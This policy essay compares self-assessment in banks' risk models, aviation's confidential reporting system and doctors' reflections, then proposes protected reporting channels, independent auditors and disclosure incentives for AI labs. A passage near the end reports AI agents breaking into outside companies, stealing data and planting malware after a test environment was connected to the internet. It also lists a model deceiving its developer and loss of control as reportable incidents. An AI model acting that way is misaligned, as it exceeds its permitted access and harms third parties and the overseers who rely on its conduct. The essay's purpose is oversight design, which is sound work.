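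By 2010, banks were underestimating defaults on loans made in the year after the new rule by about one percentage point more than on loans made in the year before it. Loans whose estimates did not affect capital showed no such difference. Banks also did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. Supervisors could easily have noticed such a drop.

Competition between banks could produce part of this pattern even if nobody deliberately understated the risk. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and make the loan. Its new loans will then turn out worse than predicted. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it does not explain the higher interest rates. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. A loan officer could have produced the same result by leaving out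 a bad impression of a company's managers.

Supervisors had approved every model in advance and required yearly checks, yet the gap lasted throughout the study period. They had to examine hundreds of models, usually one at a time, and each model covered too few defaults for them to judge it clearly. They also did not see the loans' interest rates. The researchers found the pattern by pooling the whole country's loans years later.

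International regulators responded in 2017 by agreeing on minimum values for banks' estimates and a limit on how much capital a bank could save by using its own model. Behn and colleagues sympathise with simpler rules, although Basel I's simple rules had rewarded banks for choosing risky borrowers. They doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. They do not weigh the harm against the benefits of the system that replaced Basel I, such as more lending to companies.

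### American banks rating the same loans

Large companies often borrow from a group of banks that share a single loan. In the United States, the biggest banks each report their own estimate of the borrower's risk to regulators. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used these reports from 15 banks, covering nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013, to compare each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan.

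One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median, and another's averaged 69 per cent above it. Banks with less capital relative to their risk-weighted loans tended to report lower risks. Across loan portfolios, banks short of capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point in the average probability of default. Plosser and Santos calculated that this difference could raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

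The pattern fits an attempt to save capital better than a difference in temperament, in which bolder banks would both hold less capital and worry less about borrowers. It also appeared within individual banks as their capital rose and fell, and it was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which there is less public information to contradict a bank.

Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks left relevant information out of their reports. If so, the reports were less accurate as well as inflated, but the comparison rests on only eight banks.

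Plosser and Santos did not check the estimates against actual defaults, so a bank whose estimate was below the median might have been right. The median was also a weak benchmark, since on average only two or three banks had rated each loan. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks also found large differences in estimated default risk, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute disagreement partly to incentives, but also to two honest causes, different models and unequal access to private information. Plosser and Santos's study supports the German one, but could not have established the same conclusion alone.

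### Discretion, consequences and someone to protect

In both the exam and loan cases, the people making the judgment had some discretion, a small change in their answer had a large effect, and that effect helped someone they cared about. All three conditions often hold when AI labs decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Scores tended to be more generous where the scorer had more discretion. Teachers raised more scores on exams with essays, and American banks with little capital skewed their estimates more for companies with little public information. Some German banks used an advanced version of the system in which they also estimated how much they would lose after a default. Their loans had lower risk weights but higher actual losses than loans under the basic version. The students in Helsinki were an exception, since they graded themselves more cautiously on a vaguer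 skill, but they had less at stake than the banks did.

A small change in a score can have a large effect even without a single threshold. Teachers could turn a fail into a pass by adding one or two points. The capital a bank must hold rises gradually with its estimated risk, and banks underestimated risk most where that requirement rose most steeply. A lab that replaced its thresholds with a sliding scale of safeguards might therefore get less distortion at one point and more along the rest of the scale.

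People can also bias a score without gaining from it personally. New York's teachers seem to have acted for their students, whereas German banks saved capital for themselves. A lab's testers could have both motives, since a favourable verdict helps their employer and spares their colleagues.

### When no outcome arrives to check the estimate

The banks estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year. Each borrower either did or did not, but checking the estimates still took a great many loans. If a bank gave 10,000 borrowers a 0.06 per cent chance of default when the true chance was 0.53 per cent, roughly the averages in the safest quarter of the German loans, it would expect 6 defaults and see about 53. With only 100 such borrowers, the chance of no defaults is about 59 per cent (0.9947^100) if defaults are independent, so the bank would usually see no sign that its estimate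 was too low by a factor of nine.

AI labs assess a few models a year for disasters that have never occurred. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from a model at one in 10,000 and someone who puts it at one in 100 would both expect to see no catastrophes. If the lab adds safeguards because it believes the model is dangerous, a year without a catastrophe is even harder to interpret, since the safeguards may have worked or the danger may have been slight.

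A lab's claims about what a model can do are easier to test than its claims about catastrophic risk. Researchers can give novices a task with and without the model and compare the results. But Anthropic found that such a trial may not settle whether the model would help a real attacker.

The method that exposed New York's teachers works without data on later outcomes, because the pile-up of scores was evidence in itself, but it requires many scores. When an xAI model scored just under the company's limit on lying, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had aimed for that result, since an honestly tested model could score the same. A pattern might eventually appear if labs published every run of every test, including repeats.

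Plosser and Santos's method suits AI better, because it requires only that several judges assess the same thing. Different evaluators could assess one model, and a lab whose own verdicts were consistently milder than theirs would stand out. But comparison shows only how judges differ from one another. Dee and colleagues found no sizeable group of schools that had left near-miss scores unchanged, so comparing schools would have missed most of the manipulation. Plosser and Santos also warn that if banks know regulators will compare them, they may report what they expect other banks to report. Evaluators would therefore have to reach their verdicts separately.

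New York eventually had teachers from other schools mark the exams, and the pile-up of scores at the passing mark disappeared. This worked without anyone knowing how much algebra a student had really learned. But the teachers had an official marking guide and a fixed number of points for each answer, and there is no agreed equivalent yet for judging whether an AI model is too dangerous to release.

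## Confidential reports in aviation and medicine

New York ended its teachers' lenient marking by having other people mark the exams. A regulator cannot do the same when only the person who made a mistake knows about it. If a pilot misreads an altitude and corrects the error in time, the regulator may learn of it only if the pilot reports it. For fifty years, American aviation has encouraged such reporting with protected reports, which can be used for learning but, within stated limits, not to punish the person who filed them. Trainee doctors in Britain write similar accounts with much weaker protection, and a manslaughter case made many doctors afraid to write them honestly.

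### Why the regulator handed its programme to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. The plane descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain.

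The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules for American pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975 that offered limited immunity to those who used it, but hardly anyone did. Linda Connell, who later ran its successor, says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, that the programme received no reports in six months. It probably received a few, since Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, cites testimony that reports rose about tenfold under the successor.

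Pilots had reasons to be wary. The FAA had promised immunity once before, in a near-miss reporting scheme that began in 1968. It withdrew the promise after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and it abandoned the scheme in 1971. This is the closest thing in aviation to a test of what happens when people can again be punished for what they report, but the evidence is weak. Eisenbraun took the account from witnesses who were defending immunity before Congress, and gives no figures. Pilots' groups also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it, which may have discouraged reports as much as the fear of punishment did.

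According to Connell, the main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. The FAA asked NASA to take over because NASA had researchers who studied human error and had no power to punish anyone. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 with FAA funding. The system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, one of its founders.

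William Reynard, an early director of the system, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* why such reports are worth having. He points out that accidents are rare, that they often kill the pilots who could explain them, and that survivors who admit a mistake may face ruinous lawsuits. Near misses are much more common, and the pilots are alive to describe what they were thinking.

### From filing to alert

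A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form, online or on paper, with a strip at the top for their name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They may phone the reporter to clarify details. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let the analysts hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

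NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back to the reporter and keeps no copy. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved. They code the more informative reports by type of problem and add them to a public database, where an incident's location often appears as "Airport ZZZ". NASA then destroys the original report.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In one early case, a controller cleared a pilot flying near Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave the pilot a heading through mountainous terrain. The pilot had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. Eisenbraun reports that this was the second such report from the area. Someone reading only the first could have taken it for one controller's mistake. NASA told the FAA,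 which changed the procedure.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In the first quarter it sent 130 alerts and received 108 replies, and Billings reported that action was under way on 70 of them.

### What a timely report spares a pilot

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity protects the information, so the FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish people. Transactional immunity protects the person who reports, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from a controller who saw it on radar.

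Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who breaks a regulation escapes a fine or a suspended licence if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or accident, or shown that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years. Finally, the pilot must be able to prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

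| What the report describes | Does NASA pass on the reporter's name? | Can the reporter escape a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation | No | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | No, if the FAA learns of it elsewhere |
| A violation that shows incompetence | No | No, if the FAA learns of it elsewhere |
| An accident | Yes, to accident investigators and the FAA | No |
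| A crime | Yes, to the Justice Department and the FAA | No |

Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA may record that the pilot broke the rules. The pilot then cannot get another waiver for five years.

The exclusions have different justifications. Reynard says that NASA's staff cannot put themselves above the law by withholding information about accidents and crimes. The FAA waives penalties because it considers a report a sign of a constructive attitude that will prevent future violations, which is hard to believe of someone who broke a rule on purpose. Protecting an incompetent pilot would leave that pilot flying. However, because accidents are excluded, the system does not protect people who are candid about the events that do the most harm.

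These rules also remove most of the reason to write a flattering report. To claim the waiver, a pilot shows the FAA the stamped strip, proving that he or she reported the incident. The FAA never sees the account itself, so a pilot gains nothing by making the account flattering. By contrast, a student who grades herself for marks, or a bank that estimates its own risk, is rewarded for a particular answer. But because pilots are rewarded for filing any report, a few vague lines may earn the same strip as a frank page.

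### The dispute over immunity in 1979

The original waiver was much broader. If anyone reported an incident in time, everybody involved in it escaped punishment. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver but keep the reports confidential. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. He said the waiver had stopped the agency from taking action against airline pilots 116 times in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324 cases. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

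His opponents replied that the damage was small and partly the FAA's own fault. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28 per cent of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. NASA's managers calculated that only about 3 per cent of reports concerned matters the FAA was trying to punish.

Many pilots also misunderstood the plan. The president of the pilots' union said nobody would report an incident and then "have the FAA build a case against him", though Bond had not proposed to let the FAA see any reports. Burton asked Bond whether he could safely assume that the average pilot, already suspicious of the FAA, would understand the distinction.

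They compromised that summer. The waiver now protected only the person who reported, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. In return, the ban on using the reports themselves became a formal regulation.

The number of reports NASA received rose from more than 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to about 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). This fits Reynard's view that such a system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. However, most pilots could still obtain a waiver after 1979. As Eisenbraun predicted, the new rule also gave each crew member a reason to file separately, which would increase the number of reports even if nobody became more candid.

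Avoiding punishment is not the only motive for reporting, since AOPA says about 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with infractions. Reynard adds that people often learn from having to set out what happened and why, before anyone else reads the report. Writing the report is therefore itself a formative self-assessment.

### How many reports, and how much safer

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says that the agency now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air taxi pilots sent in 53 per cent of that month's reports, and controllers and mechanics about 3 per cent each.

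These numbers cannot show how often errors happen. If pilots made 1,000 errors one year and reported a tenth of them, then made 800 the next year and reported a fifth, errors would fall by 20 per cent while reports rose from 100 to 160. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, received 14,972 incident reports in 2025 and attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. Similarly, a lab may publish more incidents than its rivals only because its staff look harder for them or talk about them more freely.

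NASA does not investigate most reports, and honest reporters can be wrong. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. It advises against using the reports to work out trends but considers them very useful for identifying hazards.

The effect on safety is even harder to establish. NASA credits the reports with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, but acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Aircraft and air traffic control equipment improved over the same decades, and there is no control group, because no comparable country's airlines went without such reports. When an advisory committee asked about safety benefits in 1979, aviation groups reported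 significant benefits and the FAA's answers were largely negative, but the two sides were in a dispute over the waiver at the time. The individual fixes are better evidence, because someone can check that each hazard was real and has been removed.

### What role Hadiza Bawa-Garba's reflections played

British doctors in training keep an e-portfolio, an online record in which they reflect on cases that went badly and what they would do differently. In 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis under the care of a trainee paediatrician, Hadiza Bawa-Garba. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and the judge gave her a suspended sentence. A medical tribunal later suspended her from practice for a year. The regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), thought this too lenient and appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court ordered that she be struck off the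 medical register. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension later that year.

Doctors had heard that the prosecution had used Dr Bawa-Garba's reflections against her. *E-portfolios, reflections and the case of Dr Bawa-Garba* gives the most detailed account of the documents. Bradshaw, who wrote it, was an adviser at the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal disputes.

| Document | What happened to it |
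|---|---|
| Her e-portfolio reflection | Neither the judge nor the jury saw it |
| Her consultant's own thoughts after discussing the death with her | Part of his witness evidence |
| A form about that discussion, which she had not signed | Attached to his evidence, but neither side referred to it in court |
| Some other personal reflections | Shared with the tribunal to show how she had improved |

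Bradshaw wrote that the prosecution's barrister had confirmed the first point, and that the court considered remarks made after the event irrelevant. Her organisation had an interest in calming its members, but she conceded that the consultant's use of the conversation would trouble some of them. A supervisor's private talk with a trainee about what had gone wrong had contributed to evidence at the trainee's trial.

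Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), however, reported that expert witnesses saw her reflections before the trial. Bradshaw says that a defence expert received confidential documents, but not the e-portfolio statement. Pulse and Bradshaw may be using "reflections" for different documents. Three years after the High Court ruling, Emery, Jackson and Herrick still wrote in *Trainee engagement with reflection in online portfolios* that her e-portfolio entries had informed the GMC's investigation. Bradshaw specifies which documents went to whom, so that account is better supported. If it is right, the e-portfolio entries, which worried doctors most, played no part in her conviction.

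### Whether doctors became less candid

Doctors' leaders expected serious harm. In March 2018, Pulse reported that representatives of local GPs had passed a vote of no confidence in the GMC and demanded that colleagues be advised to stop writing reflections. Later that year, Capsticks' *70% of GPs say writing reflective notes is unsafe following Bawa-Garba* reported a poll in which 58 per cent of GPs also said they had changed how they recorded their reflections, and 83 per cent wanted a law to keep such notes out of court.

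*Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case* (2021) reports contrary evidence from a survey of 474 doctors in England. The survey happened to run from September 2017 to February 2019, while the case was unfolding. Doctors' confidence in the GMC fell during the months when Dr Bawa-Garba was suspended and then struck off. It recovered almost completely afterwards, though doctors remained somewhat more doubtful about the GMC's disciplinary procedures. Their intention to reflect on their work and to raise concerns did not change.

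This survey has the better design, because it recorded attitudes before, during and after the scare. Doctors who are asked in a poll whether an unpopular ruling has changed their behaviour may say yes in protest. But the survey measured whether doctors intended to reflect, not what they wrote. A doctor may intend to reflect, and do so, but leave out the sentence that admits a mistake. The 58 per cent who recorded things differently could still have reported the same intentions as before. Settling the question would have required comparing what doctors wrote before and after the ruling with an independent record of their errors.

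The case shows that a false or exaggerated belief about how a record was used can frighten the people who write it. It is unclear how much fear alone damaged the record.

The portfolios had never been used only for learning. Michael Harris and colleagues, who surveyed 1,005 GPs and GP trainees, note that written reflection is part of the evidence for licensing them and for renewing their right to practise. Bradshaw adds that reflections have often persuaded the GMC to drop a case, and that in her experience only a lack of reflection has caused trouble. She meant to reassure doctors, but if reflections can save a doctor's career, doctors also have a reason to write them with the amount of remorse they think is expected.

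### What the Williams review changed

The government asked the surgeon Norman Williams to review how the law treats such deaths. His report of June 2018 dealt with a "misunderstanding" about how courts and regulators use reflections, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018). He recommended that the GMC and the opticians' regulator lose their power to demand reflective material in investigations, and that the GMC lose its right to appeal against tribunal decisions. NHS England's *Williams Review into Gross Negligence Manslaughter in Healthcare* (2019) records that the government accepted all his recommendations.

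Neither regulator seems to have used the power. *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Bevan Brittan, says there was no suggestion that they had, and the GMC told The Independent that it does not request such material. Removing the power was still sensible, since a doctor deciding what to write must consider what a regulator could do later as well as what it does now. The GMC also commissioned its own review, the *Independent review of medical manslaughter and culpable homicide*, which made recommendations on reflective practice.

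Courts could still order doctors to hand over their reflections. Capsticks' *Williams rapid policy review into gross negligence manslaughter makes 10 recommendations* (2018) notes that reflections gained no legal privilege, which would have let doctors refuse, and that Williams proposed nothing similar for negligence claims. Bradshaw had never known the police to obtain an e-portfolio by court order, but accepted that they could in exceptional cases.

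A pilot has more reason than a British trainee doctor to trust that a report won't be used against them. A regulation forbids the FAA to use the pilot's report, and NASA has returned the only copy of the pilot's name. The trainee's reflection stays on file under the trainee's name, and the trainee's protection depends largely on other people choosing not to ask for it. But if a fatal medical error counts as an accident, aviation's rules would not have protected an account of Jack Adcock's death either, because NASA would have had to pass a comparable report to investigators with the name attached.

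### Dangers that stay hidden

Confidentiality can also leave people exposed to a danger somebody already knows about. Before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew narrowly missed the same mountain and reported their mistake to the airline's new internal programme. United then warned all its pilots, but NASA's *ASRS*, a paper setting out the case for confidential reporting, says there was no way at the time to share the warning with other airlines. If TWA's crew had read it, they might have questioned their instructions. The paper also warns that companies with internal reporting systems may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad or helps their competitors.

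Defenders of confidential reporting reply that a hazard can be published without identifying the person who reported it. NASA does this through its alerts, newsletter and public database, so pilots at other airlines can learn about a confusing approach. I find no gap in this reply when the hazard is a runway or a chart.

It is less convincing where the hazard is a product or a company. To win the industry's support in 1976, the organisers agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the data, and the models stayed out until 1995. Until then, nobody outside NASA could have used the database to notice that one model kept confusing its crews.

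Passing a warning to the regulator may not be enough either. Connell says that United had also told the FAA about the confusing instructions before the crash, and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". If she is right, TWA's pilots didn't learn of the danger partly because the FAA, the one body that could have warned them, had no routine for doing so.

### How AI labs differ from pilots

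Removing a pilot's name from a report hides that pilot among many thousands. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so readers could often guess which lab wrote an unnamed report. Removing enough detail to prevent this might also remove what makes the report useful to other labs.

Pilots also have more to gain from fixing a hazard than labs do, because they may have to fly the same approach next week. A lab reports on a product it sells, and a frank account may help its competitors or lower its share price. In addition, many of the failings that matter most at a lab are decisions, such as releasing a model before the tests are finished. The FAA's waiver covers unintentional mistakes, and a company would have trouble describing a risk it chose to take as a mistake of that kind.

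A separate FAA program resembles the labs' situation more closely. Under the *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), companies that design and build aircraft can report their own apparent breaches of the rules. An FAA order protects these disclosures from public release, so passengers may never read about them.

California likewise keeps labs' incident reports from the public, but doesn't promise not to use them against the labs. NASA, by contrast, publishes many of the accounts in pilots' reports but keeps the reports themselves from officials who could punish the pilots.

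## Designs that keep improvement apart from judgment

NASA can promise pilots that the FAA will not see their reports because the FAA has other ways of judging pilots, such as radar records and flight tests. AI labs would likewise need a protected place to report problems and outsiders who can judge the labs without relying on those reports. Neither California, New York nor the European Union has created both. Most of the parts already exist in other industries, though, and economists have tested one of the most important, auditor independence, in a large randomised experiment.

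### A channel for learning and a channel for judgment

Labs would send detailed findings and near misses through a learning channel to a body that could not fine, license or sue anyone. In a separate judgment channel, a regulator would decide whether labs had kept their commitments and made their models safe enough, using evidence that outsiders had gathered or checked.

| | Learning channel | Judgment channel |
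|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Staff accounts, near misses, failed tests, doubts about safeguards | Outsiders' own tests, original logs, interviews |
| Who holds the record | A research body with no power to punish | The regulator and its outside evaluators |
| Who else can read it | Other labs that contribute, without the reporting lab's name | The public, with redactions |
| What can follow | Advice, and warnings to other labs | A published verdict, a fine, a restriction on the model |
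| How long the record lasts | The lab's name until it fixes the hazard; the unnamed version indefinitely | At least five years |

The learning channel resembles a plan in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), under which labs would report dangerous capabilities, incidents, failed safeguards and near misses. The best-known public collection of incident reports, the AI Incident Database, has more than 2,000 reports but covers only harms that have already occurred. Under the plan, governments, independent experts and other labs would receive the labs' reports, but only governments would receive details of how a lab trains its models. A lab would receive other labs' reports only if it contributed its own.

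Kolt and colleagues want the government body that receives the reports to be secure, technically competent, independent, and able to act on what it learns. The ability to act suits their purpose, which includes helping governments regulate, but it would also give labs a reason to withhold information. A channel meant for learning should therefore leave enforcement to a different agency.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology is an obvious candidate to run the channel because it has technical staff and does not fine labs. However, it is part of the Department of Commerce, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. If the bill passed, labs might trust the institute no more than pilots trusted the FAA. NASA had the advantage of being a separate agency.

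In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). Anthropic had not noticed at the time. A learning channel that shared reports among labs could prompt such searches before an attack was serious enough to make the news.

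### What may cross, and what must

The regulator should never see a protected report or use it as evidence, but it should be free to find the same problem by other means. A lab could not protect a log from auditors by attaching it to a report. This protection is narrower than the one for American pilots, who can also avoid a penalty for a violation the FAA discovers itself if they report it in time. A company with lawyers would probably exploit a waiver that broad by reporting everything, as one airline encouraged its pilots to do.

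The learning body could give the judging body anonymized descriptions of hazards and counts of how often each kind occurred. The judging body could share information freely with the learning body, because labs can learn from an audit of a competitor.

Some dangers must always reach the authorities, just as aviation's protection excludes accidents and crimes. Reports of an imminent risk of death or serious injury should reach them within 24 hours, the limit in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Reports of stolen model weights, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its own developer outside a test should reach them within 72 hours, the FRONTIER Act's general deadline for critical safety incidents. The bill counts such deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a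 single incident. That threshold is too high for a warning, because the deception might go on for months before anyone could show such a risk.

Even then, the lab need not give the regulator its whole account. The regulator needs to know quickly what happened, when, and who is in danger. Investigators could use logs and interviews to reach their own conclusions about why it happened. Employees' candid explanations could stay in the learning channel, although aviation does not protect such explanations after an accident.

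A report should stay protected permanently, because people who expect that protection to expire will write more guardedly. The hazard it describes should stay private for only a limited time, such as 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives companies that long to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If a lab had neither fixed the hazard in time nor shown why it needed longer, the learning body would tell the regulator about the hazard and name the lab, but would still withhold the report.

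These rules address much of the objection that labs would use the protected channel to hide flaws. A private report would neither stop the regulator from investigating nor excuse the lab for releasing a dangerous model. Still, a public body could know about a flaw for up to 90 days while customers did not. That is better than the lab telling nobody, but customers would lose out if the lab would otherwise have told everyone. OpenAI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research, and it might have preferred a private channel if one had existed. Labs must therefore file protected reports in addition to publishing whatever the law already requires.

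### Subpoenas and a small industry

A court could order the learning body to hand over its files. NASA protects pilots' names by not keeping them, but a body that has to check whether a lab has fixed a hazard must know the lab's name, so its files need legal protection until it can delete that name. The FRONTIER Act would exempt outside verifiers' reports from public-records requests, but that would not by itself stop a court from ordering their release in a lawsuit.

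American hospitals have stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, courts generally cannot obtain the analyses of errors that hospitals prepare for listed patient safety organisations. The act does not cover original medical records, so an injured patient can still use those to sue. It also has exceptions, including one for evidence of a crime, once a judge has examined it privately. Some state courts have interpreted the protection narrowly where state law already required a hospital to keep the record. A law for AI labs should therefore state which documents courts can still obtain, and that it protects only accounts written for the learning body.

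Keeping labs anonymous is harder because there are so few of them. The ban on using a report as evidence would still apply if everyone guessed which lab wrote it, but it would not stop customers from leaving.

The learning body could reduce this risk by publishing the remedy without describing the incident. Anthropic's discovery, for example, could have become an instruction to check whether contractors had connected any test environments to the internet. The body could also publish warnings in batches, so that their timing did not point to a lab in the news. Some hazards would still be too distinctive to describe without identifying the lab, and labs might withhold those. Individual employees are easier to protect, since the largest labs have thousands of them. An engineer could report to the learning body without being identified to the lab's managers, even if everyone knew which lab it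 was.

### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

When an assessment is used to judge a lab, someone other than the lab has to score it. New York's exam scores stopped clustering at the pass mark when teachers from other schools graded the exams. But those teachers didn't need the schools to hire them again, whereas an auditor usually hopes to keep a client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) measured the effect of this conflict of interest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system.

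| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The experimenters, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Checks on the auditor | No routine repeat measurements | Independent technicians repeated a random sample of measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, higher pay for readings closer to the repeat measurements |

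Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as New York's exam scores had clustered at the pass mark.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to hiring more honest people.

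The factories then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. Most of the reduction came from the factories that had polluted most and so had most to fear from accurate reports. This suggests that a summative assessment can also improve conduct, if it is accurate and someone is prepared to act on it.

The factories received the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each reform contributed. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model might cause a catastrophe. The Gujarat results therefore apply best to claims that an outsider can recheck, such as those about test scores, access controls and whether a lab's monitoring was switched on.

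### Random checks and rewards for accuracy

Outsiders can repeat a random sample of what a lab does, though not all of it. The Helsinki course combined self-grading with a software check on every student, whereas Gujarat's technicians checked only some readings. An experiment on workplace self-ratings found that how leniently people rated themselves depended partly on whether they expected someone to verify their answers.

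Suppose a lab publishes 50 test results and has made 5 of them look better than they should. An outsider who repeats 5 tests chosen at random has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false results. Repeating 10 tests raises that chance to 69 per cent. The lab must not know beforehand which tests the outsider will choose. The calculation also assumes that repeating a test exposes a false result, which is less certain when a model behaves differently from run to run.

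A regulator can reward a lab for predicting the outside score rather than for scoring highly. Suppose a lab thinks an independent reviewer is equally likely to give its security 50 or 70 out of 100, and it loses part of a bonus in proportion to the square of the gap between its own score and the reviewer's. If it gives itself 60, the gap is 10 either way and the squared gap is 100. If it gives itself 80, the gap is 30 or 10, and the squared gap averages 500. The lab loses the least on average by honestly reporting the score it expects.

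In Gujarat, auditors' pay in the second year gave them a similar incentive. The European code already calls for labs to give their risk staff incentives to estimate risk correctly, and a bonus of this kind would be one way to do it. The reviewer must not see the lab's score before scoring the lab, or they may simply agree with it. The bonus also cannot replace minimum safety requirements, because a lab that deserves a 20 and gives itself a 20 would earn the full bonus.

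### Making concealment cost more than the flaw

Under American competition law, companies that secretly agree to fix prices face large fines and their managers can go to prison, but the first company to confess can escape prosecution. Before 1993, the Justice Department received about one application for this leniency a year. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, and extended the protection to cooperating employees. Applications then rose to about one a month.

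The department changed several conditions at once, so the discount may not explain the entire increase. Cartel members also have to worry that a partner will confess first. AI labs have no such partners, though an employee or a hacked company may similarly expose them.

A simple inequality shows when a lab gains by disclosing a flaw it has found:

D − H < p × C

Here D is what the lab loses by disclosing, H is the value of any help it receives, p is the chance that someone discovers the flaw if the lab conceals it, and C is what the lab then loses.

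Suppose a lab has broken its own safety framework. Under SB 53 it could pay up to $1 million for that violation. Assume it pays another $1 million if it conceals the violation with a misleading statement and is caught. Assume also that the chance of discovery is 20 per cent and that disclosure brings no help. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
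|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine for the breach, whoever reveals it | 1.0 | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 | Conceal |
| Fine reduced to $100,000 if the lab comes forward | 0.1 | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 | Disclose |
| Reduced fine, but the news also costs $16.7 million in sales | 16.8 | 0.2 × 18.7 = 3.7 | Conceal |

In the first situation, the lab would also disclose if it expected help worth more than $600,000, such as a tested remedy from another lab. Sharing reports only with labs that contribute is useful because it gives a lab this reason to disclose.

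The $16.7 million is 1 per cent of a month's sales for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, about what Anthropic had in early 2026. Even this small loss of business makes the reduced fine irrelevant, because disclosure would now be cheaper only if the lab expected a 90 per cent chance of discovery. If customers punished a cover-up twice as heavily as the flaw, the expected cost of concealment would rise only to $7.1 million.

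A delayed release can cost far more. If a new model would raise the same company's revenue by a tenth, delaying it by a month would cost about $167 million, which no discount on a $1 million fine could offset.

A protected channel helps because the lab can report a flaw without telling its customers. Outsiders might still discover the flaw, but the resulting loss of sales is equally likely whether the lab reports privately or tells nobody, so it doesn't affect the choice. If a private report costs $100,000 in staff time and spares the lab the fines for concealment, the lab is again comparing $100,000 with $400,000 in expected fines, and it reports. But if the learning body advises delaying the release, the lab must again count the cost of delay, so protected reporting works best for problems that a lab can fix without great expense.

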